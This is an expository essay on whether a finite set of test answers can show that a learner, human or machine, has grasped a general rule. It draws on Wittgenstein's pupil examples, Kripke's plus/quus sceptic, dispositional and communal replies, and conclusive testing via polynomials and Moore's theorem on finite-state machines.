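# How many test cases can show that a learner has grasped a rule

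## The pupil, the number series and the question

Teachers, examiners and engineers often have to judge from a limited number of answers whether a person or program has grasped a general rule. A teacher who concludes that a child can add after seeing forty correct sums is also making a claim about the infinitely many sums the child has not tried. Engineers go beyond their evidence in the same way when they pass a calculating program after forty trial sums. Philosophers, statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how far a limited number of answers can support such conclusions.

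A *rule* is a general instruction that determines the right answer for every case in its range, including cases nobody has tried. "Add two" is a rule in this sense, but "after 4, write 6" is not, because it covers only one case. The *learner* is the person or machine being tested, and the *test battery* is the finite set of cases the tester gives the learner.

### How far the pupil must go

The best-known version of the problem is a classroom scene in the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher orders a pupil to write down series of signs according to a formation rule, starting with the natural numbers in decimal notation. The pupil first copies stretches of the series that the teacher has written out, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand from 0 to 9, and then has to continue alone. Section 143 describes several ways he can go wrong. He may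 write figures at random or get the order wrong now and then. He may also make a systematic mistake, such as writing every second number or swapping neighbours so that 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. One is tempted to say that a pupil who makes a systematic mistake has misunderstood the task, though Wittgenstein adds that no sharp line separates random mistakes from systematic ones.

Suppose the pupil gets past all this and writes 0 to 9 correctly. He must do so often, since once in a hundred attempts would not be enough. The teacher points out how the same ten figures recur in the units and then in the tens, and after some effort the pupil continues the series as everybody else does. In section 145, Wittgenstein says that we can now say the pupil has mastered the system. He then asks how far the pupil must continue the series before we have the right to say this, and answers,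 "Clearly you cannot state a limit here."

According to the text, the teacher may speak of mastery, but no particular number, such as 100 or 1,000, marks the point where he gains the right to do so. There are two possible reasons for this. "Mastered" may simply be a loose word, like "tall", so that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Or the problem may be that the pupil can write only finitely many terms of an infinite series, so wherever he stops, he might do something else on later numbers. The pupil in section 185, for example, has passed tests up to 1000, but when told to add two, he writes 1004 after 1000. A committee can make the word precise by setting a threshold, but this does not solve the second problem, because the pupil might still do something else beyond the threshold.

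McBride (1972), in *The Later Wittgenstein's Conception of Teaching*, a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of education, divides the teacher's problem into how often the pupil must be right and how far he must continue the series. On McBride's reading, the individual teacher decides neither. People who share a way of life agree, without formally deciding, on what counts as often enough and far enough, and the pupil has mastered the series when he can continue it as people in that culture do. This convincingly explains how teachers come to use the word "mastered" in much the same way. It is less help in predicting what a particular pupil will write at the next untried number, since a whole profession can share a standard that fails for an unusual pupil.

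Custom is an even weaker guide when the learner is a machine. Teachers know from long experience that hardly any children who can count to 200 do something bizarre at 201. Someone testing a new kind of machine has no such experience. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point to a related difference between human speakers and large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Other people keep correcting a speaker for as long as he talks to them, whereas a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, a set of recorded judgements about fixed cases.

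### The first word that a trainee reads

In section 157 the skill is reading, by which Wittgenstein means only turning print into sound, whether or not the reader understands it. He imagines people trained to serve as reading machines. When the teacher shows one beginner a written word, the beginner makes some sound, and now and then it happens to be roughly right. A bystander who hears this says that the beginner is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The beginner goes on getting words right, and after a while the teacher says that he can now read. Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher was wrong about the earlier word or the beginner started to read later, and if so, with which word.

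Wittgenstein replies that the question makes no sense unless we define "the first word a person reads". We might define it, for instance, as the first word of the first run of 50 words that he reads correctly.

Such a stipulation is useful because two examiners with the same record of right and wrong answers will pick out the same word, and a school can use it to issue a certificate. Schools that practise mastery learning, where pupils must reach a set mark on one topic (often 90 per cent) before they start the next, depend on a decision of this type. One odd effect of the stipulation is that whether the trainee read a word depends on what he does afterwards. If he gets word 1 right but stumbles at word 30, he did not read word 1, although the same sound would have counted as reading if he had got through to word 50.

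Fifty correct words don't settle whether the trainee will get word 51 right, or how he produced the first fifty. Section 156 describes a beginner who laboriously spells out some words, guesses others from the context and perhaps knows part of the passage by heart. He could get fifty words of a familiar text right that way. The number 50 isn't special either. Requiring a run of 40 might put the start of his reading earlier, and requiring 60 might put it later. The choice depends on whether the examiner would rather pass people too soon or hold them back too long.

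Wittgenstein contrasts the human trainee with a reading machine, something like a player piano that turns marks into sounds. It would make sense to say that the machine began to read only after someone had connected certain parts by wires, and to name the first word it read after that. For the trainee, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, and beginning to read was a change in his behaviour. Someone testing a machine can therefore ask how it is built, a question the trainer in the story never asks about the trainee.

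### Having the rule and getting the answer right

An objector in section 146 says that understanding the system cannot consist in reaching some particular number. On this view, a pupil who reaches it is only applying his understanding, which is a state that lies behind his correct answers. Wittgenstein does not think this gets us any further, because how the pupil applies the system is still a criterion of whether he has understood it. Testers nevertheless need the objector's distinction between *competence*, which is having the rule, and *performance*, which is producing the right answer on a particular occasion. Fatigue, limited memory or luck can also affect performance.

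In section 181, Wittgenstein describes someone who says he knows how to go on, but hesitates when he tries and cannot do it. He may have been wrong, or he may have been able to go on a moment ago and be unable now. Wittgenstein thinks we will say different things in different cases, and gives no general test.

A *slip* is a wrong answer from a learner who has the rule, and a *guess* is a right answer from one who lacks it. Tutoring software uses the same terms. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common method, the program assumes that a pupil either has a skill or lacks it, and estimates which from the pupil's right and wrong answers, allowing for some probability of slips and of guesses. Slips alone complicate the fifty-word standard. A trainee who reads perfectly well but slips at random on one word in a hundred will read fifty words without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰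 ≈ 0.605).

Machines, too, can give wrong answers for reasons other than lacking the rule. Barman and colleagues mention memory and the precision with which a machine stores whole numbers. They expect a learner that has the rule to get worse gradually as it reaches such limits, and they treat a sudden collapse as a sign that it never had the rule. That seems a fair presumption, but it doesn't always hold. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly until the sum needs a ninth digit, and then fails all at once.

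A guess, as defined here, is any answer from a learner who lacks the intended rule, even if luck plays no part in it. A learner might follow a different rule that happens to give the right answer on every case in the battery. His answers are still guesses, although he would give the same ones every time. Repeating the test therefore exposes learners who answered by luck but does not expose this one.

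### Continuing a series and having its rule

Section 151 uses a harder series. One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and tries to find the law behind it, until at some point he says that now he can go on. He may have been trying out formulas, thought of n² + n − 1 when the writer reached 19, and seen the next number confirm it (for n = 5 the formula gives 25 + 5 − 1 = 29). He may have looked at the differences between successive numbers, found 4, 6, 8, 10, and expected 12. He may have recognised the series, as most people recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Or perhaps he said nothing and wrote the next number, with a feeling that it was easy.

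In each of these cases he may well write 41. An onlooker who sees the 41 knows that he has continued the series and does not know how, or whether he had any formula in mind. (Nor would a formula have been enough, on Wittgenstein's view, since it might occur to someone who did not understand.)

The formula and the differences give the same number for every term, however long the series runs. OEIS's *A028387*, the entry for this series in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, continues it with 41, 55, 71 and lists many more ways to generate it. One is to multiply four consecutive whole numbers, add 1 and take the square root. The first three terms are then √(0 × 1 × 2 × 3 + 1) = 1, √(1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1) = 5 and √(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1) = 11. Using one of these methods instead of another will never cause a learner to write a wrong term.

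Other instructions produce the same terms as the formula for a while and then differ. One is to write 1 and then, in order, the prime numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5. OEIS's *A038872* lists the first of those primes as 5, 11, 19, 29 and 31, so the first five terms match Wittgenstein's example, but the sixth is 31 where the formula gives 41. Apart from the added 1, the list is not contrived, and mathematicians study it for its own sake. The instruction is a *rival rule*, which is a rule that agrees with the intended one on every case tested so far but differs from it on at least one other case. It is a rival only until the learner writes a sixth term, which would rule out one of the two rules.

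Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, develops the distinction between continuing a series and applying a rule. She points out that the pupil of sections 143 to 145 has not yet met an expression such as "+1", so he cannot be applying an understanding of what it means. Copying and continuing are part of how he comes to grasp the rule. She compares him to a baby who joins in a clapping game well before anyone could plausibly credit it with the concept of clapping. She is arguing against the philosopher John McDowell, who describes the person continuing a series as someone who already understands the instruction. Her argument relies on the text and on what is plausible about children, not on experiments. It seems right at least for the earliest lessons. If so, a pupil who continues a series correctly may still be learning the rule.

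### Three claims a tester may want to make

Suppose a tester has watched the pupil write every number from 0 to 500 without a mistake. She may want to claim only that he will be right on most cases of a stated kind, for example that he will write the correct next number for at least 99 in 100 of the numbers below 10,000. To support this claim, she has to specify those cases and choose test cases that represent them. The run from 0 to 500 represents the numbers below 10,000 poorly because it contains no four-digit numbers. But a wrong answer or two would not refute the claim.

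The claim that the pupil will be right on all cases is different, because one wrong answer refutes it. If the range is small, she can test every case, and a patient pupil could write out the numbers below 10,000 in a few days. If the range has no end, she needs some reason to think that the untried cases will go like the tried ones. She also needs to be careful about what she is claiming. No human being could write down a number with a trillion digits, so the claim is false of everyone if taken literally. It has to concern either the pupil's competence or the cases for which he has the time and memory.

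Or she may want to say that the pupil is right *because* he follows this rule. That is a claim about how he produces his answers, and it neither follows from perfect answers nor guarantees them. A pupil who had memorised the numbers below 10,000 as one long list would get them all right without having grasped the decimal rule, and a tired pupil who has grasped it will sometimes make mistakes. Some philosophers require more. *Asymmetric Communication (2026)*, which applies Wittgenstein's ideas to language models, holds that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. A tester can set that requirement aside and still ask whether the answers come from a process that carries out the instruction.

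Evidence on the plainer question has to bear on the process, so it may include the pupil's working, his own account of it, his mistakes and, if he is a machine, how he is built. Suppose he is continuing 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and mistakenly writes 42 instead of 41. If he works by differences, he will probably add 14 to 42 and write 56. If he works from the formula or knows the series by heart, the mistake will not carry over and he will write 55.

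## Why any run of right answers fits many rules

A sixth term will show whether a pupil who has written 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 is following the formula or the list of primes. A longer test can rule out more rivals, but it is easy to prove that some rival to the intended rule survives as long as even one case remains untried.

If a finite test battery leaves out even one case that the intended rule covers, at least one other rule fits all the right answers in the battery. This rival rule matches the intended rule everywhere except in one untested case, where it gives a wrong answer. It still counts as a rule because it fixes an answer for every case. The same proof works whether the battery has four tests or four million. Philosophers use the word *underdetermination* for this situation, in which the evidence fits more than one rule.

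A rival with a built-in exception may look like a trick, but a rival doesn't need one. Suppose a pupil has written 2, 4, 6, 8 and the teacher takes him to be following 2n. Those four terms also fit

2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4).

The formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives 2n when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, because one of the brackets is zero. For n = 5 it gives 10 + 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 34. Scaling the product gives other fifth terms. Dividing it by 24, for example, makes the fifth term 11.

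| Rule | n = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 34 | 132 | 374 |
| 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)/24 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 132 | 734 |

If the pupil now writes 10, his answer eliminates the second and third rules in the table, but the fourth still fits because it has an extra bracket for the extra test. If the teacher asks for a sixth term, adding a sixth bracket produces another rival. After ten right answers, a rival with ten brackets gives 3,628,822 as the eleventh term instead of 22. Dividing the product of the brackets by 3,628,800 reduces the eleventh term to 23.

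Right answers nevertheless rule out a great deal. There are 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and their answers run from 0 to 18. If a pupil might answer any sum with any of these 19 numbers, there are 19¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the whole table. Each right answer rules out 18 of every 19 tables that were still possible. After forty right answers, about 5 × 10⁷⁶ remain, and one of them is addition. This doesn't make it likely that the pupil follows one of the others, because the number only counts the tables that fit the forty answers, and children have presumably only ever followed a tiny fraction of those.

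The proof also doesn't imply that the pupil had to choose among all these rules. In section 213 of the *Investigations*, an objector says that the start of a series allows various algebraic interpretations, so whoever continues it must first have chosen one. Wittgenstein replies that a doubt was possible in certain circumstances, but it doesn't follow that the person did doubt. The pupil may have continued the series without considering any other rules, though the tester has to consider them.

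### The pupil who writes 1004

The pupil in section 185 has learned to write series of the form 0, n, 2n, 3n when the teacher gives the order "+n", and he has passed tests up to 1000. When the order is "+2", he writes 1004, 1008 and 1012 after 1000. When the teacher tells him to look at what he has done, he doesn't understand. He thought that was how he was meant to do it, and he might even point to the series and say that he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples again won't help, because they fit his rule as well as the teacher's.

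Wittgenstein suggests that "+2" naturally means to this pupil what we would express by telling him to start by adding 2, switch to adding 4 at 1000 and 6 at 2000, and keep raising the step by 2 at each further thousand. He compares the pupil to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

This is only one account of what the pupil is doing. He may add 4 forever, or go back to adding 2 after 1100. His wrong answers are good evidence that he isn't following the intended rule, but they don't show which rule he is following.

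The teacher will protest that he meant 1002 to come after 1000. In section 186 Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher also meant 1868 to come after 1866 and 100036 after 100034. He can't have thought of every such step. The teacher answers that he meant the pupil to write the next but one number after every number he wrote, and that all the steps follow from this. But the teacher and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence at any given point. Wittgenstein allows the teacher to say that he already knew about 1002, but takes this to mean something like "if someone had asked me then, I would have said 1002."

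### Plus and quus

The question has now moved from the pupil to the teacher. What makes it true that he meant one rule and not another? The philosopher Saul Kripke built *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) around this question, presenting the argument as it had struck him in reading Wittgenstein without endorsing it himself. His example is a function he calls *quus*, or quaddition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes as follows:

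x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then tells you that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. To use the word as you did before, he says, you should answer 5. Your past answers don't refute him, because someone following the quus rule would also get all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 right.

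The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. He asks only whether you meant the sum when you used the word "plus". Kripke calls the quus hypothesis wild and has no doubt that it is false. But he argues that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic challenges you to find that fact.

### Not knowing the rule, and there being no rule to know

A tester may be unable to find out which rule a learner follows, even if it is a definite rule, just as someone watching a card player may be unable to tell which card lies face down on the table. A different problem is that there may be no fact about the learner that makes it one rule rather than another, as if there were no card on the table.

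In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears illustrates the first problem by asking whether Robinson Crusoe, talking to himself on his island, might have misused words without noticing. If he did, there was a fact about his usage that he missed.

Kripke's sceptic raises the second problem. He grants you a perfect memory and access to everything about your mind and past behaviour, but claims that even an omniscient God would find nothing there that determines whether you meant plus or quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports that the philosopher Paul Boghossian therefore denies that the argument is about the limits of our knowledge. Miller defends the same reading in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*. On this reading, the sceptic's repeated questions about how you know what you meant are a dramatic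 device, and one could state the argument without mentioning knowledge.

Ginsborg agrees about what the sceptic concludes but not about how he gets there. She compares him to Descartes, who argues that he can't know he is sitting by the fire unless he knows that he isn't dreaming. On her reading, you can't rule out that you meant quaddition, so you don't know that you ought to say 125. But to mean anything by a word, you need to know how to use it in line with your earlier uses, so you mean nothing by "plus". Ginsborg thinks the other reading makes the sceptic too easy to answer, since one could insist that facts about meaning exist and that nothing more basic explains them. Miller replies that this answer is far from easy, because anyone who gives it still has to explain how people know at once what they mean, even though a claim about what they mean also has to fit what they go on to do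 in cases they have never considered. Kripke's text seems to support Miller, because the omniscient God appears in the argument as a premise and not merely as an illustration of the conclusion.

Ginsborg also answers the sceptic, arguing that you can recognise 125 as the fitting way to go on from your earlier answers, whatever you meant when you gave them. Miller objects that people remember few of their earlier sums, that no two people have the same history of sums, and that real histories contain mistakes. A child's attempt at counting in twos might run 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. It isn't obvious that 42 fits this record better than any other number. A tester who dismisses the 15 as a slip has already assumed that the child is adding 2.

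### A general instruction, and the simpler rule

You might tell the sceptic that you learned addition as a general instruction, not as a list of sums. To add x and y, you count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic will ask what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant *quount*, which is to count in the ordinary way unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, one of which held 57 marbles or more, and then to answer 5. All the heaps you have counted so far fit both words. You can explain "count" by a further instruction, but the sceptic will reinterpret the words of that instruction in the same way. Wittgenstein writes in section 198 that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

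Anyone who claims that some instruction cannot be misread must explain to the sceptic what makes it special. Appealing to a more basic instruction, such as counting, helps a tester more than it helps someone trying to answer the sceptic. When a pupil adds by counting marbles, the tester can watch many of his steps, and a rival rule has to fit those steps as well as his final answers. But she can only watch him count finitely many heaps, so more than one rule will still fit what she has seen.

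You also can't answer the sceptic by saying that you must have meant addition because it is simpler than quaddition. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact for either hypothesis to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection that it finds in both Kripke and the philosopher Crispin Wright. You know what you mean by "plus" without having to infer it as the best explanation of your past sums.

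David Lewis thought that simplicity helps determine what you meant and isn't just evidence of it. He argued that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means doing something different, and that nothing in you amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or". Lewis would say the same of Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and blue things after it. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both the properties in laws of nature and the functions of arithmetic.

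Lewis's view explains why nearly everyone regards 1004 as a departure, but it gives a tester little help in predicting what a pupil will write. Lewis chooses the most natural rule among those that fit the learner's use and dispositions, and the pupil of section 185 was already disposed to write 1004 when he was passing his tests at 900. To predict his next number from simplicity, the tester would have to assume that pupils like him tend to pick up simple rules, which could be false of some of them.

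### What the learner would say

The most discussed reply in philosophy appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Likewise, on the dispositional view, meaning addition by "plus" is being disposed to give the sum when asked. This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. You were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked you for 68 + 57, so your dispositions distinguish addition from quaddition even though your past answers fit both.

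The sceptic then changes his example to use numbers so long that you would die before you finished reading them. You have no disposition to add those numbers. Let *skaddition* be the function that gives the sum wherever you have any disposition to add the numbers, and 5 everywhere else. All your dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition. Philosophers call this the *finitude problem*.

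Simon Blackburn replies that a disposition can cover cases that could never arise. A glass could never reach the star Alpha Centauri, because it would decay on the way, but we can still describe it as disposed to break there. In the same sense, your answer to an impossibly long sum is the one you would reach by repeating the procedures you already use. Boghossian objects that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine you adding such numbers we would have to give you, say, a brain the size of the universe. With that brain you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that you have the capacity to become world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that, on Boghossian's argument, you have no dispositions for very long numbers, rather than dispositions we don't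 know.

Kripke anticipated this kind of appeal to ideal conditions. He says that if someone stuffed your head with extra brain matter, you might go insane or start to follow a quus-like rule. Stipulating that you carry out your intentions about these numbers in the ideal conditions would guarantee that you give the sum, but only if you intend to add, which is what the sceptic questions.

Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, defends a dispositional account. He sees no difficulty in a finite thing having infinitely many dispositions, since a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in a glass of water in Los Angeles, New York, Bucharest and everywhere else. But he accepts that our bodies limit which dispositions we can have. He imagines a numeral in ten-point type as long as the Great Wall of China, which he puts at 4,000 miles. Nobody could read it, let alone add it to another. Yamada concludes that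 we can follow the rule for writing down sums only where the numbers are fairly small, and he denies that understanding the rule requires being able to follow it in every instance. That seems sensible for human beings, and it means that competence has to cover more than a learner could ever show a tester.

### Mistakes that come from a disposition

Mistakes are also a problem for the view that a learner's dispositions determine what she means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learner called Smith who systematically forgets to carry. When asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes the 8, forgets to carry the 1, adds the two tens, and answers 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But on the dispositional view, she means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. This is called the *error problem*.

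Teachers see Smith's mistake in real pupils, and they too have to decide whether a child has misunderstood addition or is following another rule. Even if the child is following another rule, the answer 28 fits more than one. For 68 + 57, a child who never carries might write 115, keeping both digits of 6 + 5 = 11, or 15, keeping only the last digit.

A natural defence is to count only the answers that learners give in good conditions. In Jared Warren's detailed version, Jones means addition if, in normal situations, she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and her share of other answers tends to zero as the number of questions grows. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her thinking, such as drink, exhaustion or drugs. Warren handles very long sums by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. Column addition shows how this might work. Each column has one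 of ten digits in each row and a carry of 0 or 1, so adding two numbers of any length takes only 200 different steps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed Jones who gives the sum every time might still mean some quus-like function and be getting it wrong. Warren must rule this out without assuming in his account of normal situations that Jones means addition. *Rule-Following II*, by Reiland, reports a more general objection from Andrea Guardo, who asks why the dispositions we regard as correct should determine what Jones means, rather than the wider set that includes her disposition to make mistakes. These objections seem strong against Warren's claim about what meaning *is*, but weaker against using his conditions to find out what Jones means. A teacher who tests a rested child in a quiet room and checks the answers twice will get better evidence than one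 who doesn't, whether or not she can define a mistake in terms of dispositions.

Yamada thinks the error problem assumes that someone who follows a rule must be disposed to conform to it, and that a dispositional account can avoid this assumption. A patient might follow the rule to take a pill every six hours but take one every five because her watch runs fast. She is disposed to take a pill when it *seems* to her that six hours have passed, which explains both her rule and her failure to keep to it. The example works well for mistakes about the facts, but it isn't clear how it would help with Smith, who sees the two 19s correctly.

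Kripke's main objection to dispositional accounts is that dispositions determine what you will answer, whereas what you meant by "plus" is supposed to determine what you *should* answer. Yamada replies that following a rule involves only a standard of success. For example, someone who habitually checks his alarm clock at night but forgets one evening has lapsed from his habit, even if he has done nothing wrong. Reiland thinks that Kripke's objection succeeds against dispositional accounts of what words mean, because people use words intentionally and are guided by what the words mean. But Reiland thinks it fails against such accounts of how a mind represents things, because representing something isn't usually an intentional action.

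### A machine built to add

Perhaps you are like an adding machine, and you mean the function that your machinery embodies. *Functionalists* in the philosophy of mind hold a view of this kind. They think a mental state is what it is because of the part it plays in the whole system. *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) notes that Kripke's thoughts on the subject were for a long time generally available only in one long footnote to his book.

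The finitude problem and the error problem also arise for machines. A real adding machine can take only finitely many inputs before its parts wear out, and it may also jam or skip a digit. We call these malfunctions because we take the machine to be computing sums. Its physical makeup doesn't determine which of its movements are malfunctions, since skipping a digit might be correct if the machine were computing some other function.

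Wittgenstein noticed in section 193 that we think about machines in two ways. When someone draws a crank and a piston and expects us to work out how the parts will move, we ignore the possibility that they bend, break off or melt, so the movement seems completely fixed in advance. But when we predict what an actual engine will do, we remember that metal bends. A machine that adds for ever without error is like the one in the drawing. We can treat the actual machine on the desk as an imperfect copy of a drawn one only if we have already decided which drawing to compare it with.

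A pocket calculator's manufacturer decides what each key is for and explains this in the manual. That settles what the calculator ought to display but doesn't guarantee that it will. Looking at the circuits gives better evidence of what it will display than pressing a few more keys, and an engineer who finds a circuit that carries digits has learned something about sums that nobody has tried. This doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes the circuit's output correct, not what the circuit will do next.

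### Agreement with other people

Kripke finds none of these replies satisfactory and offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, what he calls a *sceptical solution*. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he concedes that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition, but aims to show that we can go on saying that she does. We are to ask when people may properly say this and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true. They may say it if Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. Her wrong answers mustn't be bizarre, and they should look like mistakes in following the usual procedure. Smith's 28 would be acceptable, but an answer of 5 for 68 + 57 would not.

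The practice is useful because people depend on one another's answers. In Kripke's example, a customer hands the grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts out the apples. They couldn't do business if one of them might give quus-like answers. On this account, it is simply a fact that people agree. Kripke adds that we can't explain the agreement by saying that everyone has grasped the same rule, since that would rely on facts that the sceptic has ruled out.

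It follows that a person considered in isolation can't follow a rule in the ordinary sense. Whatever seems right to a Crusoe who has been alone from birth will be right, because nobody else is there to disagree with him. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reject this because they think a practice requires only regularity, and Crusoe can do a thing regularly on many occasions. Blackburn objects that a community is no better off than Crusoe, because its dispositions are also finite. Everything its members would ever say fits the rival rule of skaddition as well as it fits addition, and whatever seems right to all of them will be right. Wright (1984) likewise holds that the community "ultimately fares no better" than the solitary speaker in securing objective meaning.

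The solution may also undermine itself. It relies on a rule for when to say "Jones means addition." If there are no facts about what accords with a rule, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether people are following this one. Boghossian has raised objections along these lines.

Kripke's account nevertheless describes quite well what examiners do. They compare the pupil's answers with their own, forgive the odd error in carrying, and say that he can add. But they can compare only the cases they have tried. A child who will write 5 the first time he has to add a number above 56 agrees with his examiners until then, and on Kripke's account they are entitled to say that he means addition.

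### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Some philosophers, called *non-reductionists*, think it is a mistake to look for a more basic fact that explains meaning. They hold that Jones means addition by "plus", but that we can't explain what this consists in by describing her behaviour, brain or experiences in terms that don't mention meaning. Kripke called this response desperate. He found it mysterious how a finite state of a finite mind could settle what to say in infinitely many cases that the person has never thought about.

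Wright replies with the example of an ordinary intention. If he intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land, his intention applies to any number of people and days that he hasn't thought of, and nobody finds this puzzling. That an intention can be general is part of what we understand by the word. Wright accepts that non-reductionists still have to explain how people know their own intentions without inferring them from evidence. Colin McGinn is less troubled by this, because he thinks the lack of a theory about something is no good reason to doubt that it exists.

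Non-reductionists can also appeal to section 201 of the *Investigations*. It begins with the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because any course of action can be made out to accord with the rule. But any course of action could then also be made out to conflict with it, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. Kripke took this paradox to be the central problem of the book, but Wittgenstein immediately says that it rests on a misunderstanding. The misunderstanding shows in the way we give one interpretation after another, as if each contented us until we thought of the next. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that "is *not* an *interpretation*", and that shows itself in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

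Wittgenstein's example in section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations* is a signpost. A walker reacts to it as he has been trained to, without consulting a theory of signposts. He counts as going by the sign because there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. John McDowell reads section 201 as removing Kripke's problem instead of solving it. The sceptic asks which interpretation you put on "plus", but on McDowell's reading, understanding a word doesn't require interpreting it. If that is correct, the regress from "plus" to "count" and on to further instructions never begins.

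McDowell's reading fits the text of section 201 better than Kripke's, since Wittgenstein explicitly calls the paradox a misunderstanding. It is less clear whether McDowell's reading answers the sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can still ask how our uses of words can be correct or incorrect, even after giving up the idea that understanding is interpretation.

### The tester who rejects the scepticism

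Suppose that the non-reductionists are right and that there is a fact about which rule a pupil has grasped. He may know it without inferring it from anything, but his teacher has to infer it from his answers and whatever else she can observe. The rival rules built at the start of this section fit his answers whether or not Kripke's sceptic is mistaken. Refuting the sceptic would assure her that there is a fact about which rule he has grasped, but she would still have to find out which rule it is.

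Even philosophers who believe in such facts accept that a learner's later behaviour can overturn an earlier judgement about him. Miller says that if a learner began confidently answering 5 once the numbers passed a certain size, and nothing else explained it, we would conclude that he had never understood "+" to mean addition. A teacher who had passed him on the smaller sums would have been wrong about him even at the time, although all his answers were correct.

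The teacher can do better if she has reason to think the pupil could be following only certain rules. If she knew that he must be either adding or quadding, and that he doesn't make slips, she could skip all 3,249 sums of numbers below 57 and ask him for 68 + 57.

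## When a finite test can be conclusive

A tester's *hypothesis class* is the set of rules she treats as possible for a learner. If a teacher only has to tell adding from quadding, the class has two members. A set of test cases is conclusive when the intended rule is the only one in the class that gives the right answer to every case. Some rules outside the class also fit the answers, but the tester has some reason to think this learner isn't following them.

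A few tests can identify a rule even when there are infinitely many possible rules. Suppose the teacher knows that the pupil works out each term of a series from a polynomial in n of degree at most d, meaning that it contains no power of n higher than n^d. Then d + 1 terms are enough to identify the polynomial. If two such polynomials agree at d + 1 values of n, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d with at least d + 1 zeros. Such a polynomial must be zero everywhere, so the two polynomials are the same.

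The four terms 2, 4, 6, 8 are therefore enough for a teacher who can rule out degrees above 3 to identify the rule, because the product of four brackets that produced 34 as the next term has degree 4. But she can't get this bound from the terms, since any five terms fit some polynomial of degree 4 or less. No number of terms alone could show that the rule for the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 is a quadratic, although a sixth term of 31 would show that it isn't.

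Two test cases can be enough even without a limit on the degree, if the teacher knows that the coefficients are non-negative whole numbers. Suppose she asks for the value at n = 1, which is the sum of the coefficients, and the pupil says 9. She then asks for the value at n = 10, and he says 324. No coefficient can be larger than 9, so the digits of 324 are the coefficients, and the rule is 3n² + 2n + 4.

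### Moore's theorem and the combination lock

*Finite-state machines* are a much broader class of learners than those that calculate polynomials. A finite-state machine takes one input at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the input together determine its output and next state. A locked turnstile, for example, doesn't let someone through when they push the bar, but after they insert a coin, the same push does.

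*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes a theorem about these machines that Edward F. Moore proved in 1956. For any machine and any experiment on it, there is another machine that gives the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart. Moore concluded that no experiment can pick out a completely unknown machine from all machines of this kind.

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short argument for the same conclusion. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for N inputs and then do something else, but it needs states to keep count. A machine that matches a two-state machine on every sequence of 1,000 inputs, but not on all longer ones, must have at least 1,000 states. Experiments can't rule out such a machine because, as Fields explains, observations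 can show that a system has at least a certain number of states but never that it has no more.

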